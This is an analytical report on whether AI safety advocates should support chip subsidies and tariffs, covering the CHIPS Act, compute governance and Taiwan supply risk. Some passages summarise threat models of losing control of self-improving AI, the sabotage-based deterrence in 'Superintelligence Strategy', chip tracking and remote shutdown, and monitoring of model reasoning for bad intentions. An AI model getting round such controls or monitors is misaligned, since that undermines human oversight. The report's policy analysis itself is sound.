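# Should AI safety advocates support or oppose chip industrial policy?

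## Chip subsidies, chip tariffs and why AI safety advocates care about them

Chip industrial policy is government action to change where companies make computer chips and how many they make. Governments use grants, tax credits, loans, equity stakes and tariffs. The main US policy is the CHIPS and Science Act (CHIPS Act), which President Biden signed in August 2022 to fund domestic chip manufacturing and research. AI played little part in the planning. Dan Kim, former chief economist of the office that distributed the manufacturing money, recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with Dan Kim and Hassan Khan About CHIPS* that ChatGPT "wasn't a thing at the time" and that few people were thinking about AI.

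The most advanced chips now train and run AI systems, and their computing power, or compute, largely determines which firms and states can build the most capable systems. AI safety advocates, the people and organisations mainly concerned about catastrophic or uncontrolled outcomes from advanced AI, therefore became interested in a policy that Congress wrote for other reasons. Some think that factories at home or in allied countries make AI easier to govern, while others think that subsidised factories mean cheaper compute and faster races between firms and states.

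### How an AI chip is made

Most AI runs on graphics processing units, chips originally developed for rendering images. Nvidia designs most of those that go into data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) put its share at over 90%. Nvidia has no fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers), so it sends its designs to a contract manufacturer, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

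Inside the fab, machines build up circuits on the wafer layer by layer. Printing the finest patterns requires extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines for it, and developing them took decades and billions of dollars. The industry labels each generation of chipmaking in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced processes, although the numbers no longer match any physical feature on the chip. "Leading-edge" production uses the newest of these generations.

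The processor then needs memory that can feed it data quickly enough, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Three firms make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. In the last step, advanced packaging, a manufacturer joins the processor and the memory stacks into a single unit. TSMC does much of this itself. The world's largest independent packaging and testing firm, ASE, is also Taiwanese, and so is Foxconn, which The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure to share AI* (2026) describes as Nvidia's largest maker of AI servers. A new fab in Arizona therefore gives the United States only the processor part of an AI chip.

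Taiwan's share of leading-edge chip production is usually put at about 90%. One basis for this is a 2020 figure cited by Sastry and colleagues, which gave TSMC roughly 90% of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung the rest. That figure excludes the chips Intel makes for itself and predates TSMC's fabs in Arizona, so it is a poor number to quote for 2026. But Taiwan still leads. The Straits Times' *Taiwan's chip prowess is built on democracy and rule of law* (2026) calls TSMC the main producer of the advanced chips behind AI, even as the company invests $265 billion in American factories. President Trump has claimed that the United States could take 50% of the world chip market. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied in July 2026 that American capacity was unlikely to match TSMC's in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's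 Taiwan production capacity* (2026). Kung has an interest in saying so, but he could point to the 16 fabs, plus advanced packaging plants, that TSMC plans in Taiwan, as listed in ANI's *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026).

### What the United States pays for

The CHIPS Act provides about $52 billion for semiconductors and about $200 billion for scientific research, including work on AI, quantum computing and robotics, according to Stanford HAI's *What the CHIPS and Science Act Means for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The $280 billion total that people often quote therefore overstates what the law does for chips. The $52 billion includes $39 billion for manufacturing subsidies and $13 billion for research and workforce training. Congress also created a tax credit, which is separate from the $52 billion.

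The manufacturing money went first to fabs, mostly as grants but also as loans and loan guarantees. The Commerce Department has since moved on to the fabs' suppliers. Mondaq's *CHIPS Act Funding Opportunities* describes an open competition that offers grants and debt financing for plants that produce chipmaking equipment and materials such as gallium, germanium and specialty gases.

The research money has openly turned towards AI. In July 2026 the Department of Commerce announced letters of intent with seven companies for $874 million, to improve what it calls the compute supply chain. GlobalFoundries may get up to $300 million for optical links beside AI processors, Kepler up to $245 million for a new type of AI memory, and Multibeam up to $140 million for packaging technology. Of the seven awards, only OBSIDIA's looks like something a person worried about controlling AI hardware might have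 asked for. The company may get up to $34 million for ways to detect counterfeit or malicious components and trace where chips came from. In October the department added $389 million for power electronics and materials. Channel NewsAsia's *US to award $389 million in R&D funds for power semiconductors* reported that the department had by then made 19 research awards in recent months from a $10 billion fund. In both rounds the government takes minority stakes in the companies. Christopher Cytera, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), welcomes the shift from counting fabs to funding bottlenecks but notes that letters of intent are not final awards.

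The tax credit gets less attention than the grants but may well cost more. A company that builds a factory for chips or chipmaking equipment can claim back a share of its investment. Congress set the share at 25% in 2022 and raised it to 35% in 2025, so a qualifying investment of $20 billion now earns a credit of $7 billion instead of $5 billion. The higher rate applies to property that enters service after 2025. Construction has to begin by 31 December 2026, but plants that open years later can still qualify. Holland & Knight's *Section 48D Deadline Is Near* explains that a company can meet the deadline by starting significant physical work (such as pouring a foundation, but not clearing the site) or by spending 5% of the total cost, provided that it then keeps the project going.

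The credit will expire at the end of the year unless Congress extends it. On 19 November 2026 two senators, the Republican John Cornyn of Texas and the Democrat Mark Kelly of Arizona, introduced a bill to extend it by five years, and the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee. The South Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*, notes that Samsung and TSMC have major sites in those two states, and that companies have announced more than $825 billion of American chip investment since the law passed. If half of that sum qualified at 35%, the credit would come to about $144 billion, nearly four times the whole manufacturing grant fund. This is only a rough illustration, since some plants opened under the old rate and some announced plants will never be built, but it shows that the credit could make up most of the subsidy. Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, wants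 Congress to let the credit lapse because he regards it as a subsidy for data centres and the AI build-out. Michel writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and is not an AI safety advocate, but safety advocates who oppose the subsidies worry about the same mechanism.

The Biden administration had awarded Intel up to $7.9 billion in grants, payable as the company finished construction or hit production targets. In August 2025 the Trump administration used the unpaid part to buy shares in the company. Intel announced that the government would receive 433.3 million shares, a 9.9% stake, in return for $5.7 billion of grant money still outstanding and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. The stake is passive, meaning the government gets no board seat or special right to information and votes with the board on most matters.

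The Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) valued the stake at $27.1 billion, counting all 433.3 million shares at the closing price of 1 December 2026. Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* reports that Intel issued about 275 million shares at closing and had released only about 24 million more by late September, with the rest waiting on further Secure Enclave payments. At the same price, the shares in government hands would be worth closer to $19 billion. In exchange for the stake, the Commerce Department dropped the project milestones on the accelerated money and gave up its right to claw back earlier grants. These concessions matter more to the dispute over AI than the stake's value, because a later administration traded away existing subsidy conditions and could do the same with safety conditions.

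Tariffs also give companies a reason to produce chips in the United States, by making foreign chips more expensive. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president impose these import duties on national security grounds.

### Compute governance

None of this would interest AI safety advocates much if chips were just another industrial good. The reason they care is an idea called compute governance, which means steering AI development by tracking, allocating or restricting chips and computing power. Its founding statement is the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, 19 authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other institutions. (They credit an earlier sketch to T. Hwang in 2018.)

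They argue, roughly, that a government with some control over the supply of chips would also have some control over AI development. Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and compute. Once data and algorithms are public, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and governments have a bad record of stopping that. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute comes from physical chips, which can't be copied that way. It also matters a great deal, because developers have kept getting better systems by using more of it. The compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, while the performance that a dollar of hardware buys doubled only every two years or more. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips.

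Four properties make that practical, according to the paper:

- Compute is detectable. A large AI cluster has tens of thousands of chips and draws tens of megawatts, and it sits in a building that needs permits, cooling and a big power connection. Someone could hide one underground, but at a cost.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. And while one user is running a computation on a chip, nobody else can use that capacity.
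- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and measure the operations per second, memory and bandwidth of each. Compare this with trying to measure the talent of a research team.
- It comes from a concentrated industry. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML each dominate a step that a newcomer would need years to copy.

The paper argues that governments could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do it, and enforce rules against reckless projects. Its examples include an international register of AI chips and chips that an authority can limit remotely. It acknowledges that better algorithms reduce the compute a given capability needs, that some dangerous systems need little compute, and that restrictions give other countries a reason to build their own supply chains. It also raises concerns about privacy and concentrated power, and its authors disagree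 about which of the example policies would be desirable.

A government also doesn't always do what it could. The paper's main example of a rule then in force was a 2023 executive order that required American companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, though chips were still just as easy to count.

The paper lists chip subsidies among the things governments already do with compute, but says it does not mean to suggest that they are wise or effective. It also names changing the overall pace of AI progress as one possible use of control over compute. Subsidies for fabs can affect that pace by adding to the total supply of chips. They also affect the fourth property, in a direction that depends on who builds the fabs. A TSMC fab in Arizona leaves the same company in charge of fabrication but puts some of its machines under American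 law. A revived Intel that made AI chips for outside customers would be a second source, which is good for security of supply but less good for anyone who wants a single chokepoint.

### The dispute in miniature

A year before that paper came out, and about six months after the CHIPS Act passed, a few people briefly discussed the law on an online forum for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI. The first poster feared that more investment in American chips could help companies such as OpenAI get past the computing limits they faced. Britain and the European Union also seemed likely to start their own programmes.

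The first replier argued the opposite, that everyone is safer the more of the supply chain runs through countries willing to regulate AI, because a developer trying to escape their rules would need years to build a supply chain elsewhere. Another commenter doubted that the United States and Europe were the willing ones, since both are known for valuing individual liberty and China seemed at the time to be regulating chatbots more strictly than America. The first replier answered that it depends on the kind of regulation: Western governments have long controlled weapons exports to protect their lead and would probably treat dangerous AI the same way, whereas China cared more about AI's social harms.

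The exchange was brief and nobody brought any data, but it already contained most of the later argument. The fear in the opening post depends on whether subsidies really add computing power that AI companies would otherwise lack. The reply depends on which governments would use their control. The exchange used China as the comparison, which is wrong for onshoring (moving chip production into one's own country), because the leading-edge fabs that the United States wants to attract belong to Taiwanese and South Korean companies. The reply therefore needs Washington to be a more willing regulator than Taipei or Seoul, and no one offered evidence for that. American behaviour since then is mixed evidence, as Washington has restricted exports of AI chips to China but has also scrapped its own reporting rule for large training runs.

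### Who counts as an AI safety advocate

In this report, an AI safety advocate is someone whose main concern is preventing extreme outcomes from AI. Among these outcomes, Sastry and colleagues list mass surveillance to oppress populations, biological weapons, threats to international stability, and AI that deliberately causes harm because its goals differ from those its makers intended. They add that mismanaging such risks could end in human disempowerment or extinction. A senator who wants factories in his state or a chip company that wants its tax credit doesn't count as a safety advocate, even if they back a bill that safety advocates also support. Safety-minded policy researchers are a somewhat wider group. They work at policy institutes, and catastrophic risk is a reason for their work on chips and compute, often alongside other reasons such as competition with China.

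AI safety advocates also want different things. Some want AI development slowed or halted until someone knows how to make it safe. For them, more compute adds to the danger wherever it comes from, although they have good reason to want the chips under governments that could enforce a halt. Others want democracies to stay ahead because they expect somebody to build very powerful AI anyway. They think a comfortable lead would give democracies time for safety work and the standing to set rules for everyone else. For this group, more compute at home is good as long as rivals don't get it too.

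Many people hold some of both views, but the distinction matters a lot for chip policy. A fab in Arizona that replaces one in Taiwan adds no computing power to the world, so someone who wants AI development to slow down can accept or even welcome it. If the fab adds to what TSMC would have built anyway, that person has reason to object, while someone who wants democracies to lead in AI has reason to be pleased.

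## The case for support: secure chip supply under allied control

AI safety advocates who favour chip subsidies can give three separate reasons. Fabs outside Taiwan could keep producing chips if China attacked or blockaded the island. A government has firmer legal authority over factories on its own soil than over factories abroad. And countries that control the supply of chips can offer or withhold them when negotiating rules for AI. Someone could accept one of these reasons and reject the other two, though writers on the subject tend to treat them as one argument. The reasons also don't all support building fabs in the same place.

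### Insurance against losing Taiwan

The insurance argument holds only if Taiwan's output could stop suddenly, the loss would hurt the United States and its allies more than it would hurt China, fabs elsewhere could replace enough of the lost chips to matter, and companies wouldn't build those fabs without public money. A safety advocate also has to believe that AI would be more dangerous with China in the lead.

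American officials heard a version of this argument well before ChatGPT. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google chairman Eric Schmidt, published its *Final Report* in March 2021 after two years of work. Kwon's *Eric Schmidt*, a news story about the publication, reported Schmidt's warning that the United States could lose its lead in AI because it depended on Taiwanese companies. The commission wanted a domestic base for designing and making chips. It asked for $35 billion for research and manufacturing plus a refundable investment tax credit, according to *AI Commission Calls for Federal Investments in Semiconductor Manufacturing and Research* by SIA, the American chip industry's trade association, which welcomed both proposals. Congress went further a year later with the CHIPS Act. The commission was concerned with American leadership in AI, so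 its report is more a precursor to the safety argument than an example of it.

Schmidt returned to the subject four years later with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) has about a page on chip factories. Because Hendrycks is a prominent safety advocate, that page is probably the best-known argument for subsidies by anyone in AI safety.

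They argue that the world relies on Taiwan for high-end AI chips, and that many analysts, none of whom they cite, put the chance of a Chinese invasion in the next decade in double digits. In their view, an invasion would cut the West off from new AI chips, while China would suffer less because it has been funding its own chip industry. The West now has a decisive advantage in AI chips, they say, but after an invasion China could gain a decisive advantage in AI itself and perhaps become the world's only dominant power. They conclude that nations should build advanced fabs "within their own territories", with government subsidies covering the extra cost of making chips at home.

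The paper argues that domestic chip fabs would secure supply, reduce dependence on outsiders and improve a country's bargaining power. Once AI agents do valuable work, it argues, a nation's economic power may depend on how many AI chips it has, and domestic fabs can increase that number. It compares this investment to the Manhattan Project, which spent heavily on enriching uranium at Oak Ridge as well as on designing the bomb at Los Alamos.

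One supporting claim, that China puts the equivalent of a CHIPS Act into domestic chipmaking every year, needs better evidence. The only source given is a 2024 Reuters story about a single state fund of $47.5 billion. That is close to the $52 billion in the CHIPS Act, but it is the size of the fund, not yearly spending. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) put Chinese subsidies at $15 billion a year, which would take about three and a half years to match the CHIPS Act. That figure is old, and Khan warned that the full extent of the subsidies was opaque, so the true number may well be higher now.

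The comparison between the West and China doesn't depend on that number, but it does depend on how long China would take to move ahead, which Hendrycks and his co-authors don't estimate. Losing Taiwan would stop the flow of new chips from there, but the chips already in American data centres would keep running, and Samsung, Intel and TSMC's Arizona plants would keep producing. China's fabs would have to outproduce all of these plants for long enough to overcome the existing stock. It seems much more plausible that an invasion would narrow the West's lead than reverse it. A narrower lead would still justify paying for some insurance, though perhaps less than a reversal would.

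The insurance argument includes no target for how many fabs to build or what share of Taiwan's output they should be able to replace. The premise that companies need public money is better supported. Khan cited an industry analysis that found American fabs more expensive to own than fabs in Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore or China, and he thought incentives could close the gap. But the higher cost is also a reason to consider cheaper protection. The Hudson Institute's *Regaining the Digital Advantage* warned against reflexively bringing home the costliest parts of the supply chain and recommended that governments look for the measures with the greatest leverage on both the demand and supply sides.

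### How the subsidies fit with sabotage and chip tracking

Chip factories are a small part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is mainly about a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The idea is that if one state tries to build AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, because the state might lose control of the AI or use it against them. Sabotage could begin with spying and hidden interference, go on to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme, end with missiles aimed at data centres. The paper argues that this threat already exists and that governments should make it more stable, for example by agreeing on what each step of escalation means and by letting rivals inspect AI projects.

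The second part of the strategy, which aims to keep powerful AI from terrorists and small rogue states, calls for governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the declared chips were still there, with help from tamper-evident cameras. The chips could report their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres and shut down if moved to an unauthorised country. Worn-out chips would go through verified disposal so that nobody could secretly resell them.

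A government can subsidize chip production while treating chips like enriched uranium, because the proposal is only meant to keep chips from the wrong people. The United States enriched its own uranium at Oak Ridge and guarded it, and a country could likewise produce many chips and track every one. Superpowers would still compete, but the authors suggest they compete in chip production instead of trying to be the only state with capable AI. The proposal sets no limit on the total number of chips, so tracking won't much reassure anyone who thinks the danger grows with the total amount of compute.

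The subsidies fit less easily with MAIM. If sabotage reliably stops bids for dominance, China's advantage after an invasion of Taiwan shouldn't make it dominant, because the United States could sabotage any Chinese project that went too far. One possible answer is that deterrence sometimes fails, and that it is safer when neither side falls far behind. That is a fair case for some domestic capacity, since *Superintelligence Strategy* also says that superpowers won't accept a large disadvantage in AI.

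The same reasoning counts against building far more capacity than is needed to replace Taiwan's output. A country that pulled well ahead in chips could put its rivals at the kind of disadvantage that, under MAIM, leads to sabotage. The paper also lists chip fabs as possible targets, so a fab in Arizona would be safe from an invasion of Taiwan, but an employee could still sabotage it. MAIM is therefore a stronger argument for building enough capacity to keep the balance after a war than for racing to make the most chips.

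When *Superintelligence Strategy* matches threats to responses, it pairs domestic chipmaking with the shift in economic power towards countries with many chips. It pairs the loss of control over AI systems that rapidly improve themselves with mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), and doesn't claim that fabs would help anyone keep control of AI.

### Legal authority over the factories

The legal argument is closer to the usual concerns of AI safety. If only a few fabs can make advanced chips, the governments with authority over those fabs can decide who gets chips and on what terms. The argument holds only if chips stay hard to make elsewhere, the law actually applies to the fabs, and the governments use their power to make AI safer. The first replier in the 2023 forum exchange relied on all three assumptions.

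Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, had already made a more careful version of this argument. Leading-edge fabs had become so expensive that few companies could afford them. By their count, 94 chipmakers could produce the 180-nanometre chips that were new in 1999, but only three made or planned to make 5-nanometre chips. The few remaining chipmakers would be either in democracies or in China. China could not equip its fabs alone, because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held over 90% of the market for chipmaking machines and China made only about 2% of them.

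So Khan and Flynn wanted the three countries to stop selling China the advanced machines. They estimated that as the machines already in China wore out, its share of world chip capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% after adjusting for quality. World demand for chips would stay the same, so production would move to the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. Those countries could keep selling China chips for peaceful commercial use while refusing to supply its military and surveillance agencies.

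This argument supports export controls, but it gives no reason to prefer a fab in Arizona to one in Taiwan. Khan and Flynn were also wary of the kind of subsidy Congress later chose, a 35% tax credit for investment in chip factories. They thought tax breaks for research could correct a real market failure, but tax breaks for capital investment in a single industry risked sending money to the wrong places. Their objection was about economic efficiency, though, and a strong enough security reason could outweigh it.

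Khan himself moved towards onshoring within a year. In his 2021 paper he still thought that no country could realistically bring the whole supply chain home, but he now wanted grants and tax credits for leading-edge fabs in the United States. The country's share of world fab capacity had fallen to 10%, and it had no contract manufacturer with a process more advanced than 12 nanometres. He argued that foreign fabs might be less reliable in a crisis and that foreign governments might arrange for hidden backdoors in chips. These are reasons of supply and security, and they don't show that the US government needs American fabs to govern AI.

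They aren't needed for the same paper's plan to govern AI through chips. Khan proposed that sellers report who in countries of concern was buying advanced AI chips, and how many. The United States and its allies could then cut off developers whose unsafe or unethical work might start a race to the bottom on safety. He thought the simplest tool was an American export rule covering chips made abroad with American equipment or software, which would include chips from TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. But he preferred an agreement with allies, because such a rule is hard to enforce and imposes on them.

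American fabs would spare the US government some of that trouble. They would add less to its power over American AI companies, because it can already regulate those companies directly, wherever their chips come from. Control over the chip supply matters most when the developer is in another country.

### Bargaining power

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) builds a plan on bargaining power, which Hendrycks and his co-authors mention only in passing. Cullen O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, named the plan after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share the civilian benefits of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Countries that joined would make three commitments.

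- They would regulate advanced AI at home, under common standards aimed at catastrophic risks. Governments would watch the largest users of cloud computing to find the developers that the rules should cover.
- They would share the benefits, especially with poorer countries. This could mean cheap access to AI models, computing capacity, help with adapting models to local needs, or cash.
- They would keep dangerous AI out of the hands of countries that stayed outside, through export controls on chips and cloud computing and through better protection against theft.

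The commitments support each other. Sharing benefits compensates countries for the burden of the safety rules, and export controls stop outsiders from undercutting those who follow the rules. Each country would write the common standards into its own law. International experts would inspect, members would review one another, and a country that broke the rules could lose access to AI chips and software. O'Keefe saw a risk that a country would collect the benefits and then leave with chips and models, so he wanted a design that would survive such defections.

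The plan depends on the power to cut off someone's supply of chips. O'Keefe thought the United States and its allies already had this power because together they contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. He counted Taiwan's fabs among their strengths and did not propose moving them.

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the trade more explicit. An international agency would certify each country's rules for advanced AI, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips, so access to chips would be a main reason to take part.

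Allied control of the chip supply works only if other countries want the chips and have nowhere else to get them. O'Keefe concedes that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken his plan unless China joined. Khan and Flynn wanted chip sales to China for civilian use to continue, partly to give China less reason to make its own.

Governments may also prefer to use their bargaining power for goals other than safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised the Trump administration to use chips as leverage for deals with geopolitical swing states, as part of a replacement for the Biden administration's country-by-country export limits. It also warned that too much control would shut American companies out of foreign markets. Such a deal might include safety rules, but it might just as well be about trade or keeping a country away from China.

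### Where the fabs need to be, and who needs to be in charge

| Argument | Does it need fabs in the United States? | Does it need a government that wants to regulate AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Only if allied fabs might be unavailable in a crisis | No |
| Legal authority | Not if allies cooperate or American export rules reach their fabs | Yes |
| Bargaining power | No, if the allies can withhold chips together | Yes, and it must accept rules for its own developers |

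The best reason to build fabs in America is insurance against a war over Taiwan. Such a war could also disrupt production in South Korea and Japan, which are nearby, and an ally might keep scarce chips for itself. Fabs in Europe would be farther from the war, but their host countries could still keep the chips. Hendrycks and his co-authors are inconsistent about whether fabs need to be domestic. They recommend fabs in each nation's own territory, but later ask only that Western countries develop guaranteed supply chains, which an allied fab could provide. An American fab is poor insurance if its processors still have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

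The insurance argument works even if the government has no interest in regulating AI, which makes it easier to win support for in Washington. But this also gives less reason to expect that the policy will make AI safer. The policy would protect the West's supply of chips, and its effect on safety would depend on how Western governments and companies use them.

The other two arguments depend much more on who is in office. O'Keefe's plan works best if governments regulate their own developers in good faith, and he admits that they may be lenient with national champions or build advanced AI themselves. He also cited President Biden's executive order on AI as one sign of American readiness, but President Trump revoked it six months later. A government could also use its authority over fabs to speed up AI development. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe and reject a government superintelligence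 project that would use the Defense Production Act to direct chips to a single site. More fabs under American law would make such a project easier to supply.

Moving too much production to the United States could hurt the bargaining plan. O'Keefe wanted formal procedures to limit unilateral action by the most powerful members. Taiwan and South Korea have strong influence in any such arrangement because the other members need their fabs, and they would lose some of that influence if the United States could manage without those fabs. Subsidies that spread advanced fabs among several allies would suit his plan better than subsidies that draw them all to the United States.

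## The case for opposition: cheaper computing power and faster races

Fabs outside Taiwan would be useful in a war, but they would also produce chips in peacetime, which worries AI safety advocates who oppose subsidies. If public money leads companies to make more AI chips or sell them for less, developers can build more powerful systems sooner, and researchers have less time to learn how to control them. Other governments may respond with their own subsidies, leaving the world with far more chip capacity than any single government planned for.

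### From a subsidy to faster AI

The argument is a chain, and a subsidy does harm only if every step holds:

1. A government pays part of the cost of chip factories.
2. Companies build more fabs than they would have built without the money.
3. The new fabs add to the supply of AI chips or bring down their price.
4. AI developers buy more computing power, and their systems improve faster.
5. Safety researchers and governments have less time to prepare for dangerous systems.

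The argument fails if TSMC would have built the same fab without subsidies, if the fab makes chips for cars, or if Nvidia keeps the savings as profit. Only evidence can settle how much computing power the subsidies add, and how soon.

The claim that subsidies add capacity has some support. In *After the CHIPS Act*, Kannan and Feldgoise (2022) expected the law to expand the world's total fab capacity as well as move some of it to the United States. They counted the expansion as a benefit because fabs in Taiwan and South Korea had been running nearly full in 2021 and couldn't keep up with demand. Their paper came out eight days before ChatGPT, and they were thinking about shortages of chips for cars and electronics.

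Kannan and Feldgoise also wanted government research money to go into new chip technologies, because companies were finding it harder and more expensive to fit more transistors into the same space. The acceleration argument may apply better to this research than to fabs. A fab in Arizona can replace one in Taiwan, but a cheaper way to make AI memory could lower costs at every factory that adopts it. However, the research may not succeed, and it may take a decade to reach the market.

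The link between compute and AI progress is stronger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards new algorithms largely as discoveries that developers make as they use more compute, and writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that progress on algorithms tends to go with access to compute. More chips can now speed up AI research by running more research agents as well as by training larger models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI's research agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday by mid-August 2026, after doing less work than the humans before June. A person still stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours.

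Pachocki thinks no company has solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He doesn't discuss chip subsidies, but if he is right that time is short, anything that speeds up AI progress has a downside.

He also gives a reason to doubt the last step of the chain. Some safety methods became possible only with more capable AI, so more compute supplies some of the tools for safety work even as it leaves less time for it. For example, OpenAI's researchers can look for bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which they could do little of before models reasoned in writing. Pachocki's strongest reason for training smarter models quickly is to defend against other people's AI.

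### Rival subsidies

Kannan and Feldgoise warned of a subsidy race in which each country supports only its own chip industry, and they wanted the United States to coordinate with its allies to prevent one. They also expected that Congress would have to pay again to keep leading-edge fabs in the country. Intel's chief executive was in effect already calling for a second CHIPS Act in January 2024, when the Commerce Department had paid out only several hundred million dollars of the original $39 billion, according to *CHIPS 1, CHIPS 2 . . . CHIPS X* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute think tank.

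The claim that the United States started the race is much harder to support. China was already subsidising its chip industry heavily before the CHIPS Act passed, and American export controls give it a reason to continue regardless of American subsidies. South Korea launched its "K-semiconductor belt" plan in 2021, a year before the American law. A more defensible claim is that once several governments subsidise fabs, each finds it hard to stop, because companies can build their next factory elsewhere.

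In November 2026 the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, found that 14 economies, including South Korea, had used government policy to create excess manufacturing capacity, and proposed tariffs on their goods. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea’s chip expansion* describes the case against Korean chipmakers. South Korea's 2021 chip plan combined 510 trillion won (about $380 billion) of private investment with tax breaks, infrastructure, deregulation and training. In July 2026 companies pledged about 800 trillion won more for a new cluster in the Jeonnam-Gwangju region. Greer's office accused President Lee Jae Myung of pressing firms such as SK Hynix to keep expanding at home, and warned that the new plants could create a glut of memory chips as soon as they open, even if demand stays high.

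Greer's complaint is about unfair competition, but opponents of faster AI development also fear a glut. AI chips depend on Korean memory, and a surplus of it would make computing power cheaper. The surplus might not last, since falling prices can force manufacturers to close plants. If governments paid to keep those plants open, computing power would stay cheap for longer.

But Greer's findings are weak evidence that a glut is coming. The Supreme Court struck down many of the administration's earlier tariffs in February 2026, and The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) explains that the new ones would help to replace them. The administration therefore had a strong interest in finding excess capacity. In The Korea Times' *Korea challenges US claims of state-led manufacturing overcapacity* (2026), South Korea's trade ministry rejects the finding, saying that companies invest in response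 to demand, and a Korean trade analyst adds that much of this demand comes from the American AI industry. If Greer is right, the subsidies are adding chips that the market wouldn't have produced, but if the ministry is right, companies would have built most of the capacity anyway, and the subsidy race adds much less computing power than the size of the subsidies suggests.

The proposed tariffs probably won't slow the expansion. Korean goods would face a rate of up to 15%, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026). Many already carry a 12.5% tariff over forced labour, so the new tariff would add at most 2.5 percentage points for those goods. Semiconductors that already face a Section 232 tariff would be exempt. Greer could raise the rate to 25% if he judges that South Korea isn't keeping its commitments, which include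 investing $350 billion in the United States. The ministry plans no major change to its industrial policy.

Lee Jong-hwan, a professor of semiconductor engineering at Sangmyung University, thinks the United States mainly wants more chip factories on its own soil. He advises South Korea to go ahead with its plans at home and to talk to the Americans about additional production lines in the United States. If companies build in both countries, American pressure will have increased the world's chip capacity.

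The complaint also covers semiconductors in China, Japan, Taiwan and Singapore. China's tariff rate could reach 40%, compared with 20% for Japan and the European Union. The findings on the EU concern cars, chemicals and pharmaceuticals, although European governments subsidise chip factories too. Someone worried about a subsidy race would probably want these governments to agree on limits. Threatening 14 of them with tariffs at once may make that harder. In *USTR’s Overcapacity Findings*, Gundermann (2026) expects the tariffs to hurt American efforts to reduce excess capacity.

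### Altman's plan to raise trillions

The most public argument about adding to the world's supply of AI chips began with a plan by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In January 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he hoped to raise $8 billion to $10 billion for a chip venture. A few weeks later the Journal put the figure at $5 trillion to $7 trillion, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeking up to $7T for chip venture* (2024) recounts. Altman had reportedly talked to the government of the United Arab Emirates. Seven trillion dollars was about 13 times the value of all chips sold worldwide in 2023. The figure came from unnamed sources, so it is best to treat it as a sign of ambition.

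AEI reported that Altman was also lobbying congressional leaders for a government-backed venture to build fabs for AI chips, perhaps with TSMC or Samsung. AEI accepted the case for subsidizing a backup to Taiwan, but thought Altman wanted public money to make the industry more competitive, which it considered a weaker reason.

Most early critics of Sam Altman's chip plan had concerns other than losing control of AI. Daniel (2024), in *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*, quotes the investor Sam Lessin, who called the plan showmanship, and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, who worried about the water and minerals it would use. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI critic, raised concerns about jobs, misinformation and cybercrime, and asked, "What's the rush?" Altman replied that people could work hard to secure the future or write newsletters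 about why he would fail.

The journalist Garrison Lovely made the safety objection in Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*. He contrasted the plan with OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman had written a year earlier. Altman thought it safest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI generally smarter than humans, to come soon and for more powerful systems to follow slowly, which people in the field call a slow takeoff. One of his reasons was that an early AGI would leave "less of a compute overhang", meaning fewer spare chips for its successors to use.

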